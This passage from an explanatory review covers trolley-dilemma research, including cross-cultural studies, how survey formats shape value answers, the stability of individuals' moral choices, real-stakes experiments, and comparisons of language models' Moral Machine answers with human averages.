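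Bago and colleagues repeated the analysis with nobody excluded and again found the effects of personal force and intention in all three clusters, so the exclusions did not create those results. A limitation remains because the tests compare clusters rather than countries. About 43 percent of the Eastern participants came from China, and a cluster's average can show an effect that is absent in some of its countries.

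### Personal force and intention

The table shows how many points the average rating fell on the nine-point scale in the trolley dilemmas, after all exclusions.

| Cluster | Pole instead of trap door (personal force) | Trap door instead of side track (intention) | Extra fall when force and intention combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 | None (0.11 the other way) |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
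| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.23 |

Personal force lowered ratings everywhere, by between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the speedboat dilemma, it also lowered them, by 1.18 points in the Eastern cluster, 0.72 in the Southern and 0.51 in the Western. The effect was smallest in the Western cluster in both dilemmas, so it is clearly not peculiar to Western students. Touching the victim seems to matter much less than using force, since pushing him by hand instead of with a pole changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point.

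The intention effect looks larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bago and colleagues ran the trap-door scenario in their first study and the side-track scenario in their second, so they did not randomly assign participants to one or the other. The scenarios also differ in more than intention, so dropping a man through a trap door may seem worse than turning a trolley towards him for reasons unrelated to whether his death is a means.

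Greene and colleagues had also found an interaction, in which intention matters more when the agent uses personal force. Bago and colleagues tested this with four scenarios that covered every combination of intention and personal force. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and required a factor of at least 10 before accepting an effect. The factor was well above 10 in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. They had planned for at least 1,800 people per cluster, but only 323 remained in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern.

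When the researchers added back participants who already knew such dilemmas, the Southern cluster passed, and the Eastern estimate went from zero to an extra fall of 0.85 points, which was still inconclusive. With no exclusions at all, the Eastern cluster passed too. In the speedboat dilemma, only the Western cluster passed in these three analyses, though the Southern cluster also passed in a separate analysis of people who already knew such dilemmas. The interaction may therefore be common to all three clusters, but the experiment does not establish that.

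### The predicted link with individualism

Bago and colleagues had expected the interaction to be stronger in collectivist cultures. They reasoned that using force on someone arouses guilt and shame, which people in collectivist societies feel more often and more intensely. The Bayes factors for this prediction were 1.2 in the trolley dilemma and 0.9 in the speedboat dilemma, so the data favored neither the prediction nor its denial. Without exclusions, the speedboat data moderately supported the prediction, but that analysis was not originally planned.

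The measure of collectivism may be part of the reason. It records how far a country differs from the United States, and the supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* gives Britain and China the same score. The national samples also differed in ways unrelated to collectivism, such as age. The average participant was 44 in Japan and 19 in Thailand.

A country's collectivism did not predict how acceptable its participants found the sacrifice overall, either. But individuals who scored higher on "vertical individualism", measured with statements such as "Winning is everything", rated the sacrifice as more acceptable in both dilemmas. Bago and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that individualism may make people less emotional and so more willing to accept the sacrifice.

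### The same contrast as a yes-or-no question

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological findings at many sites, included two pairs of trolley scenarios from a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues. In the first pair, 71 percent of participants judged it permissible to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, and 17 percent judged it permissible to push a man in front of it. Hauser and colleagues had found 89 and 11 percent.

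In the second pair, the agent throws a switch in both scenarios, but the death is the means of saving the five in only one of them. 53 percent accepted the death as a means and 64 percent as a side effect. The gap shrank from 54 points to 11 when nobody had to push, which fits Bago and colleagues' finding that personal force is important.

Klein and colleagues pooled the answers from all sites for these figures, so the percentages do not represent any population. They concluded that results across the whole project depended little on where the data were collected. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a reanalysis, found that the project's samples varied little in culture and that it had low statistical power to detect cultural differences. The project is therefore good evidence that the contrast between diverting and pushing is easy to reproduce,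 but poor evidence that cultures hardly differ.

### The Yali, the Mayangna and the Miskito

International surveys usually reach people who can read a national language and use a computer. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) point out that this excludes most members of small-scale societies, where people live among relatives and neighbors they know well. Winking and Koster knew of only two earlier trolley studies in such societies.

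Sorokowski and colleagues gave Yali farmers in Papua, Indonesia, a version of the trolley dilemma about a falling tree. The Yali rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five, and did so less often than any population in earlier research. The researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives might kill to avenge him, since revenge killings are common among the Yali.

Winking and Koster found the opposite in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, who grow most of their own food. Besides the usual trolley scenarios, the study included versions about stampeding cattle. A man could close a gate to send the herd towards one person instead of five, or push someone off a fence into the gap, which would stop the herd but kill the person he pushed.

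In their first study, 95 adults looked at a picture, heard a scenario and said whether they would act. About 94 percent would pull the switch in the trolley version, and the same share would close the gate in the cattle version. Fewer would push, 78 percent in the trolley version and 62 percent in the cattle version. This difference was statistically significant only in the cattle version, but each scenario had only about 30 answers.

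These answers were not very stable. Among the 47 people interviewed twice, the share refusing to act rose from 8.5 to 27.7 percent. Winking and Koster can only speculate about the cause, but they mention that the unrelated interviews held before the dilemmas may have contributed.

Their second study used a five-point scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", with faces to help people who could not read and a middle point for "neither good nor bad". The 120 participants now judged a man who had already decided to sacrifice one person. In every scenario, at least 60 percent called his decision good or very good, and no more than 22 percent called it bad or very bad. But pushing hardly lowered the ratings. The average was 3.70 for the switch compared with 3.64 for the push, and 3.68 for the gate compared with 3.44 for the push off the fence.

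The second study also tested for omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. In one scenario, a truck is speeding towards five pedestrians, and a bystander says nothing as another man walks into its path, which saves the five. In the other version, the bystander calls the man into the road. Participants rated silence and calling almost the same, at 3.51 and 3.58, and a pair of scenarios about cattle gave a similar result.

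Abarbanell and Hauser had earlier found no omission bias in a Maya community in Mexico. They suggested that people in close-knit communities imagine the characters as knowing one another, which makes letting someone die seem as serious as killing him. The Maya participants rated acting and failing to act as equally bad, but the Mayangna and Miskito participants rated them as equally good.

### Which findings hold when the method changes

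Researchers have used several questions to ask about diverting and pushing. The figures below are the percentages of participants who accepted the sacrifice when given two possible answers.

| Study | Question | Divert | Push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues, 2007 | Is it permissible? | 89 | 11 | 78 |
| Many Labs 2 | Is it permissible? | 71 | 17 | 54 |
| 42-country web survey | What should the man do? | 81 | 51 | 30 |
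| Nicaragua, trolley | Would you do it? | 94 | 78 | 15 |
| Nicaragua, cattle | Would you do it? | 94 | 62 | 32 |

In every comparison, people accepted pushing less often than diverting. In most of these comparisons the push adds both force and intention, but Bago and colleagues changed force alone and found that it still lowered ratings in all three clusters. The direction of the personal force effect is therefore the best-supported finding in this literature, since it appears with both yes-or-no questions and ratings.

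The Nicaraguan ratings are the main reason for caution. With about 60 people per scenario, Winking and Koster could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one Bago and colleagues isolated, but not one as large as the difference between diverting and pushing in Many Labs 2. At most, then, the effect goes in the same direction across societies. Its strength varies a great deal, and some of that variation may come from the method.

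Support for pushing ranges from 11 to 78 percent in the table, and the wording of the questions cannot explain all of this variation. Anyone who thinks the man should push must also think that pushing is permissible, so at least as many people should agree that it is permissible. Yet 17 percent agreed with this in Many Labs 2, while 51 percent in the web survey said he should push. The studies also differed in their participants, pictures and order of scenarios, and these figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

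The results from small societies also make it hard to claim that most people everywhere would sacrifice one person for five. The Yali were less willing to do so than any of the 42 national samples in the web survey. The Nicaraguan villagers were more willing than all of them, except that a slightly larger share of the Vietnamese sample accepted a push than of the villagers in the cattle version.

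### What people's reasons reveal about their answers

Researchers usually call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", because it saves more lives, and refusing it "deontological", because it respects a rule or a right. Bago and colleagues warn that these labels classify answers and can't show which principle a person followed. For example, if the Yali refused because they feared revenge, they were weighing consequences, but the standard scoring would still count their refusal as deontological.

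People can refuse to act for different reasons even where revenge killing is not the issue. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*, researchers asked groups that had agreed on an answer to explain it. Some of the groups that chose not to act said that every life is precious and that numbers cannot settle the matter, or that nobody has the right to decide who dies. Others mentioned the legal trouble that would follow a killing, and others blamed the five people for standing on the tracks. A machine trained only on these groups' preference for "no action" would lack the information needed to determine whether its answer should change if the five were there through no fault of their own.

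In Nicaragua, 86 percent of participants in the second study commented on at least one rating without being asked. They gave a reason about saving more lives after 40 percent of ratings, and did so much more often after favorable ratings (50 percent) than after unfavorable ones (10 percent). This helps answer the worry that villagers were simply agreeing with whatever the interviewer described. The first study also helps, because it did not present the sacrifice as a decision somebody had already made.

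Some Mayangna villagers considered more than the number of lives in the scenario. One said that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community. Another said that five deaths would be a great loss because the Mayangna are few, and a third thought of the children the five men would leave behind. An elderly man said that the victim's family would try to kill the man who acted, but still approved of the act because it saved five people. Fear of the same kind of revenge had apparently led many Yali to disapprove.

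A focus group of three men and one woman then agreed that one should always save the larger number, even if it were only two against one. But they also said they would not close the gate if the person on the other side were a woman. Their answers to the standard scenario alone would have looked like a commitment to saving the larger number.

The larger sample of Bago and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a questionnaire instead of comments. The questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarian thinking. Acceptance of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with willingness to harm some people to benefit others, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with equal concern for everyone's welfare. Someone who approves of the push is therefore not much more likely than others to hold the impartial concern that attracts many philosophers to utilitarianism.

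Standard dilemmas are also ambiguous because saving the five nearly always requires action, so people who refuse to push the man in Footbridge give the same answer whether they are following a rule against killing or would rather not get involved. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a version in which the man is already falling towards the track, where his body would stop the trolley, and a bystander could catch his arm. Someone following a rule against killing might well catch him, while someone who would rather not get involved would let him fall.

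The reasons people give for their answers are useful evidence, but people may come up with them after answering, and those who volunteer a comment may not be typical. In Nicaragua, a research assistant translated the comments, and the two coders agreed only weakly on which ones appealed to rules or rights. The finding that only 1 percent of ratings came with such a comment is therefore less reliable than the figure for saving lives.

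These reasons affect how we should interpret both agreement and differences between cultures. Two populations can give the same answer for unrelated reasons, which would make a shared value look more common than it is. They can also value lives in the same way but answer differently because they expect different consequences. For example, a Yali man who thinks that one killing will lead to others is weighing more than one death against five, even if the scenario includes only one.

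### Dilemmas in people's own words

People gave all of these reasons after hearing the choices. A stricter test would describe only the situation and ask people what is going on, what the bystander could do and what would matter in deciding, before offering any options. Emotion researchers did something similar when they had Hadza participants name feelings without a list of words. Neither Bago and colleagues nor Winking and Koster tried this with a moral dilemma, so we cannot tell from their results whether people would have seen a choice between one life and five if nobody had presented it that way.

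Some people seem to look for other ways out of the dilemma. One villager in Nicaragua praised the man for realizing that the others would not hear him if he screamed, which suggests that the villager had considered a warning. In the text that Bago and colleagues used, Joe is too light to stop the trolley by jumping himself and has no time to take off the workman's backpack. Such details force a choice between the given options, but they also rule out answers that some people would have given first. Bago and colleagues asked participants in all 45 countries to type a reason after the trolley dilemma, but their published tests do not use those responses. Researchers could code them to find out how often people who gave the same rating had different things in mind, without collecting new data.

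## Whether people's fixed-option answers are stable and match what they do

Most of the studies described so far collected each person's answers in one sitting and treated them as that person's view. But people might answer the same question differently a week later, or act differently if the choice were real. Survey researchers have worried since the 1960s that people's answers change from one survey to the next, mainly their answers to questions about politics and general values.

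### Rating values and ranking them

The World Values Survey, whose map of cultures Awad and colleagues compared with their own clusters, has interviewed national samples in more than 100 countries since 1981. For many questions, respondents give ratings. They say how important family, work and religion are in their lives, and place acts such as cheating on taxes on a ten-point scale from never to always justifiable. Other questions limit how many options they can choose. Respondents may pick up to five of eleven qualities that children should learn at home, and they choose the first and second most important of four national goals: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Interviewers don't offer "don't know" as an answer, but record it if a respondent says it.

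The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed two other widely used questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey (1992), people rate more than fifty values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first choose the value that matters most to them and the one they most oppose, to get a sense of both ends of the scale. In the later Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much that person resembles them.

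Ratings let people endorse everything, while rankings force them to make trade-offs. Suppose a respondent called Marta rates five values from 1 to 6 and then ranks them:

| Value | Rating | Rating minus her average | Ranking points (5 = first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 6 | +0.8 | 5 |
| Freedom | 6 | +0.8 | 4 |
| Safety | 5 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Tradition | 5 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Wealth | 4 | −1.2 | 1 |

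Marta's ratings suggest she thinks all five values matter, even wealth, which she ranked last. She had rated caring and freedom equally, but the ranking required her to break the tie, and she put caring higher.

If a burglary then makes safety more important to her, she might raise its rating to 6 and leave the others alone. But if she is ranking the values, putting safety first lowers caring to four points and freedom to three, although she values both as much as before. The points in a ranking always add up to 15, so one value can gain points only if another loses them.

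A different weakness of ratings is that some people give high numbers to everything. A less enthusiastic respondent who answered 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 would have the same priorities as Marta. Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average from their ratings, which gives both respondents the scores in the third column. But these adjusted scores always add up to zero, so they depend on one another much as ranks do. After the burglary, Marta's adjusted score for freedom would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The adjustment also hides whether a person holds all five values strongly or hardly cares about any of them.

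Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys*, compared ratings and rankings of children's qualities in an American survey. Both formats put the qualities in much the same order of average importance, but self-direction and conformity looked like opposites in the rankings and much less so in the ratings. The average order was therefore more robust than the conclusion that people who value one quality reject another.

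The best-known claim of agreement in this field comes from Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), which found that people in most countries rated benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) highest on average, and power among the lowest. Nobody had to choose between these values, so forced choice cannot have created the order. A wish to look good might have contributed to it, since few people want to tell a researcher that they value power more than kindness.

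When people choose from a short list, their answers can depend on which options it includes, a problem emotion researchers also had with their labels. Clarke and colleagues tested the World Values Survey's four-goal question in Canada and Germany by replacing "fighting rising prices" with a goal about creating jobs. This changed how many people counted as caring more about freedom and participation than about economic security. The original list had no economic goal that respondents who worried about unemployment but not inflation wanted to pick.

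Moral judgments can also depend on the format of the question. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants. They found that asking for the judgment in a different way could reverse which action people judged more moral.

### Opinions that begin with the question

A non-attitude is a survey answer from someone who held no opinion until the interviewer asked. The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. That result would occur if only 30 percent of people had settled opinions and the rest answered at random.

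Converse had another reason to suspect that people were guessing. Their answers differed about as much after two years as after four, whereas if people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers closely fitted a model with two groups, one whose answers never changed and one that answered at random. The model fitted the other issues less well.

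Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, tested what happens when people can say they have no opinion. The option typically drew an additional fifth to a quarter of respondents. When people were asked whether Russia's leaders were trying to get along with America, offering the option raised the share without an opinion from 15 to 38 percent. Among those who gave an opinion, agreement rose only from 59 to 63 percent. A middle option typically drew an additional 10 to 20 percent of respondents and also changed the balance between the two sides little.

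These shifts are large, but they affected the majority much less than Bigman and Gray's equality option did. The people who opted out of the Russia question had been fairly evenly divided, whereas nearly everyone who wanted men and women treated equally had chosen to save women when forced to pick.

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues reported that about a third of people in the Cincinnati area gave an opinion on repealing an imaginary "Public Affairs Act" when the question had no "no opinion" option. Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. Schuman and Presser found a similar pattern with a real but obscure farm trade law, on which about 30 percent gave an opinion without such an option and about 10 percent with one. They concluded that many people guessed what the law did from its name and then answered sensibly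 on that basis. Non-attitudes therefore need not be random, and people who guess from the same words can all lean the same way.

Achen (1975) challenged Converse's interpretation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. He argued that people might have real, stable attitudes that vague questions measure badly. In a simple version of this model, the correlation between answers in two interviews equals the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of the underlying attitude. With three interviews, researchers can separate the two:

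reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is also 0.4, and the stability of the attitude is 0.4/0.4, or 1. Answers that looked close to guesswork would then come from attitudes that had not changed. The model also explains why a longer gap between interviews made little difference, since the same amount of error affects each one.

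If answers were unstable because people lacked opinions, people with little education or interest in politics should have given much noisier answers. Achen found that their answers were hardly noisier, which favors his explanation. But the "true attitude" in his model is only the center around which a person's answers vary, and even a nearly indifferent person has one. The model shows that unstable answers can contain a real leaning, but not that the person would care if the decision went the other way.

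### The same kidney patients on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated moral choices many more times than Converse's interviewers had repeated political questions. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in varying order to make them harder to recognize. The larger of the two studies analyzed responses from 52 people.

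Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious winner, and participants chose consistently more than 99 percent of the time. The other three were difficult. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had waited only three years and had no dependents. Participants chose A 53 percent of the time. Across the three difficult pairs, 12 to 14 percent of answers differed from the choice the same person made more often. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

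This measure makes the answers look steadier than they were, because it cannot exceed 50 percent even for someone who chooses at random. The published averages and spreads imply that a person answering the same difficult pair twice would give different answers about one time in five. Boerstler and colleagues also cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

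Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. For the pair described above, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. When asked to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Answers changed more often when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person could pick different patients on different days while following the same rule. Some participants in the study by McElfresh and colleagues could choose to flip a coin, but Boerstler's participants could not, so some of the changed answers may have come from people who consistently preferred not to decide.

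The researchers also trained a model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, predictions matched on 80 percent of pairs for models of the same person on different days, and on 73 percent for models of different people. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each same-person model used one session's answers, whereas the models of different people used all their sessions and so were less affected by noise. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated someone who always applied one strict rule, predictions from separate sessions matched on only 89 percent of pairs. Fitting the models to so few answers could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

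*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, between 6 and 20 percent of answers to a repeated pair went against the person's usual choice, with more changes when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person's answers from different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Converse had looked for this pattern as a sign of real change, but here it was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), so most of the variation probably did not accumulate over time. The sample was also limited to people who kept returning, a minority of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

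Models fitted to individuals made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict random choices. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over time. Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may just have been tired. A developer would want to use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but could not tell from the choices alone which case applied.

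For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about how they make moral decisions involving patients. Participants weighed the patients' features differently and often used shortcuts. Some changed their opinions, and some were unsure of their choice because the description left out information they wanted. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each of these behaviours is, but a model trained only on people's choices would treat all of these choices alike, regardless of how people reached them or how sure they were.

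### Choices with real consequences

Someone whose answers never change might still act differently in a real dilemma. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students into a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know this. Other students from the same pool only read about the situation and said what they would do.

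Of the 192 students in the laboratory, 16 percent left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34 percent of the 83 who imagined the choice. All the students had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version, but the ratings did not reliably predict who pressed it in the laboratory. The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed it and how much doubt and discomfort they felt. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

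The students probably doubted the shocks more than they would have doubted real ones. On average, they said they had been 55 percent sure that no shock would come, although only 12 had been certain. They were asked during a debriefing that also revealed the deception, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. Leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results.

The most serious criticism came from Evans and Brandt, who pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in the other do not establish that the two links differ. Their direct test found no significant difference. In a reply to four published commentaries, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the study could not settle whether the links differ, and added that it was too small for this test, with less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized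 difference. Timing may also have mattered, because the laboratory group rated the dilemmas one or two weeks before facing the mice, while the others imagined the mice after finishing the ratings.

Plunkett and Greene objected that trolley dilemmas are for studying the processes behind moral judgments, such as why the same people judge Switch and Footbridge differently, not for predicting who will do what. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended research on hypothetical cases, partly because people judge others who face such decisions even if they never face one themselves. Both arguments are good defenses of moral psychology, but they are less useful to researchers who want to use the answers to design a car, since designers need to know what the public would want when the car actually hits somebody.

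Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had run real-life versions before the mouse study. In one of these, participants could divert meals from some children in an orphanage to others, and their choices matched what other people judged to be right. Bostyn and Roets reply that the experiment had provided the meals, so the children benefited no matter what the participants chose. Taking away a benefit may feel different from causing pain.

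Later work found that hypothetical answers have some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues presented 794 people with three apparent volunteers who were working with the researchers. Two would receive real, painful electric shocks unless the participant redirected the shock to the third. The paper reports that earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

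Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain more fairly, since some of the volunteers had already received a shock. A stable value could produce this kind of inconsistency. Bostyn adds that people's first decisions did not predict their second. Two-thirds of people made the same choice twice, but that is about the share we would expect if 79 percent redirected the shock each time and the two decisions were unrelated.

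Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) came closer to the life-and-death stakes of the original problem in *Ends versus Means*. They arranged a donation to treat tuberculosis patients in one Indian state, enough to save one life on average. Participants could redirect it to another state, in which case the researchers would triple it, enough to save three. For one group, each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect. For another, the decision was hypothetical. In the first group, 24 percent declined to redirect the donation, compared with 21 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

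So the average hardly changed when lives were at stake, but a person's trolley choice was a poor guide to their wider moral behavior. The same participants played eleven other games with real consequences, including some where they had to lie or pay a bribe to produce a larger donation. Trolley choices correlated weakly with lying (0.16) and not significantly with behavior in the other ten games. Refusing to redirect the donation therefore does not show that someone generally puts rules before consequences.

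Dickinson (2026, *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*) contacted 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier and had them decide which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. Those who had always minimized deaths in the earlier survey were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize losses every time. However, some questions had an empty track, and getting those right requires attention more than any moral principle. When Dickinson counted only cases with something to lose on both tracks, the difference was 7 points and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

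### When individual answers need to be stable

Whether unstable answers matter depends on the claim that researchers base on them:

| Claim | What must be stable |
|---|---|
| Most answers favor patient A | The population average |
| People accept diverting a trolley more than pushing a man | The difference between two averages |
| Sixty percent of people prefer patient A | Each person's preference |
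| A decision aid should choose A on this person's behalf | That person's preference, and the model fitted to it |
| People who accept the sacrifice are less religious | Enough of each person's answer to tell people apart |

The first two claims can hold even when individuals' answers are quite inconsistent, since the average can stay stable, as it did in Bénabou and colleagues' trolley experiment. The mouse experiment shows that averages can change too, although a majority chose to redirect the shock in both versions.

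Random mistakes also make a majority look smaller. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer A, and each person picks the option they don't prefer with probability *e*. The share of answers for A is then *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. If 90 percent prefer A and 14 percent of answers are mistakes, 79 percent of answers will be for A. Such mistakes therefore cannot inflate agreement in forced-choice studies.

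Repeating the question would not reveal whether people are following a cue. People who pick the woman only because sex is the one difference mentioned could do so every time, and the majority for saving women would then be just as large a month later.

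## Language models given the same dilemmas

A visitor to the Moral Machine answers thirteen dilemmas in a session, too few to measure that person's preferences. A language model can answer tens of thousands, so researchers can estimate all nine effects for a single model and compare them with the human averages. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) made the first such comparison. Later studies applied the method to dozens more models and treated a model as better aligned with human preferences the closer its effects were to the human averages from the website.

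### From a picture to a distance

Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios by the original site's rules and described each one in words. In one description, three elderly pedestrians "were flouting the law by crossing on the red signal", whereas the website showed the signal in a picture. Takemoto then asked the models which case is better for autonomous driving and allowed two answers, "Case 1" and "Case 2".

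Takemoto discarded replies in which a model picked neither case. These were about 5 percent of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, almost none of those from Google's PaLM 2, and 20 percent of those from a small version of Meta's Llama 2. A larger Llama 2 hardly ever picked a case, so Takemoto left it out. The human data also lack such responses, since visitors who accepted neither outcome could only leave the site.

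The remaining answers give an AMCE for each of the nine factors. To sum up how far a model is from people, Takemoto used the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to nine dimensions:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Here *m* stands for the model's AMCEs and *h* for the human ones. The table shows the calculation for three factors for GPT-4, using rounded values from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

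| Factor | People | GPT-4 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females over males | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The fit over the large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.34, and the square root of that is 0.58. With all nine factors, the result is between 0.7 and 0.8 for most versions of GPT-4.

GPT-4 exaggerated the human preference for sparing females and reversed the human preference for sparing fit people. Each difference adds 0.09 to the sum, so the distance doesn't show whether a model exaggerates human preferences or contradicts them.

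The distance also has no natural scale, so it helps to compare it with the score of a system that chooses at random. All nine of that system's AMCEs would be close to zero and, going by the published human figures, its distance would be between 1.1 and 1.2.

### The same direction, but more sharply

In Takemoto's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the choices closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were furthest away. Most of the models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. They were also more one-sided than people. Visitors to the website only slightly favored pedestrians and females, while every model except Llama 2 clearly favored them, making decisions that Takemoto called "uncompromising".

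Bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models released up to late 2024, all since replaced by newer ones, and found the same pattern. GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans and for sparing more people were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for visitors. This means GPT-4 spared the humans in over 95 percent of dilemmas about species, while visitors did so in about 80 percent. Most of the later GPT-4o models had an AMCE of about 0.8 for sparing lawful pedestrians, twice the human figure.

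There were exceptions. GPT-4o's preference for the young was weaker than people's (0.2 compared with 0.5), and GPT-3.5 soon had almost none. Three of Anthropic's Claude models favored people who were less fit or of lower status. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and the next version favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Google is unlikely to have intended that reversal, so some of these preferences are probably accidents of training.

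bin Ahmad and Takemoto report a median distance of 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. About half of the open models were thus no closer to the human figures than a coin would be. So were Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, at 1.2, though their answers were anything but random. They had strong preferences, some of which ran the other way.

Part of the sharpness comes from comparing one system with a crowd. Suppose 75 of 100 visitors always spare the younger group and 25 always spare the older one. The crowd's AMCE is 0.5, even though every visitor is completely one-sided. A model that always spared the younger group would be as consistent as any visitor but would score as too extreme. To match the crowd, it would have to spare the older group in a quarter of the accidents.

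The written scenarios may explain some of the remaining difference. Website visitors who had opened the written description also showed larger effects, and models always receive that description. Takemoto offers two other explanations: that training rewards confident predictions, and that the training text comes largely from Western sources, where the preference for saving more people is strong. The study didn't test either explanation.

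### One hundred and seven languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question. The researchers wrote 460 short dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to cover 107 languages, and presented each dilemma in two orders, for a total of 98,440 versions. Because models trained to be cautious often avoid a clear answer to such questions, the researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves, up to the point where the model had to name the group the car should save.

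Very few of the 19 models matched human preferences well overall. Their scores were fairly similar across major and minor languages, although the researchers had worried that models would do worse in languages with few speakers and little training text.

However, the people and the models had answered different questions. Jin and colleagues left out the swerve and the traffic signals, so in most of their dilemmas the two groups at risk differed in only one respect. The same was true of Bigman and Gray's written survey, and in its two-option version a much larger majority chose to save women than on the Moral Machine website. A model that answered exactly like those respondents would look badly misaligned by the website's figures, even though it agreed with the people who had been asked the more similar question.

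### Bigger models come closer

Open models differ enormously in size, which researchers count in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. The distance *D* fell with size *S* roughly as a power law:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

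A language model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to the human figures, because 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. In the simplest version of the fitted model, the expected distance is about 1.4 for one billion parameters and 0.7 for one trillion.

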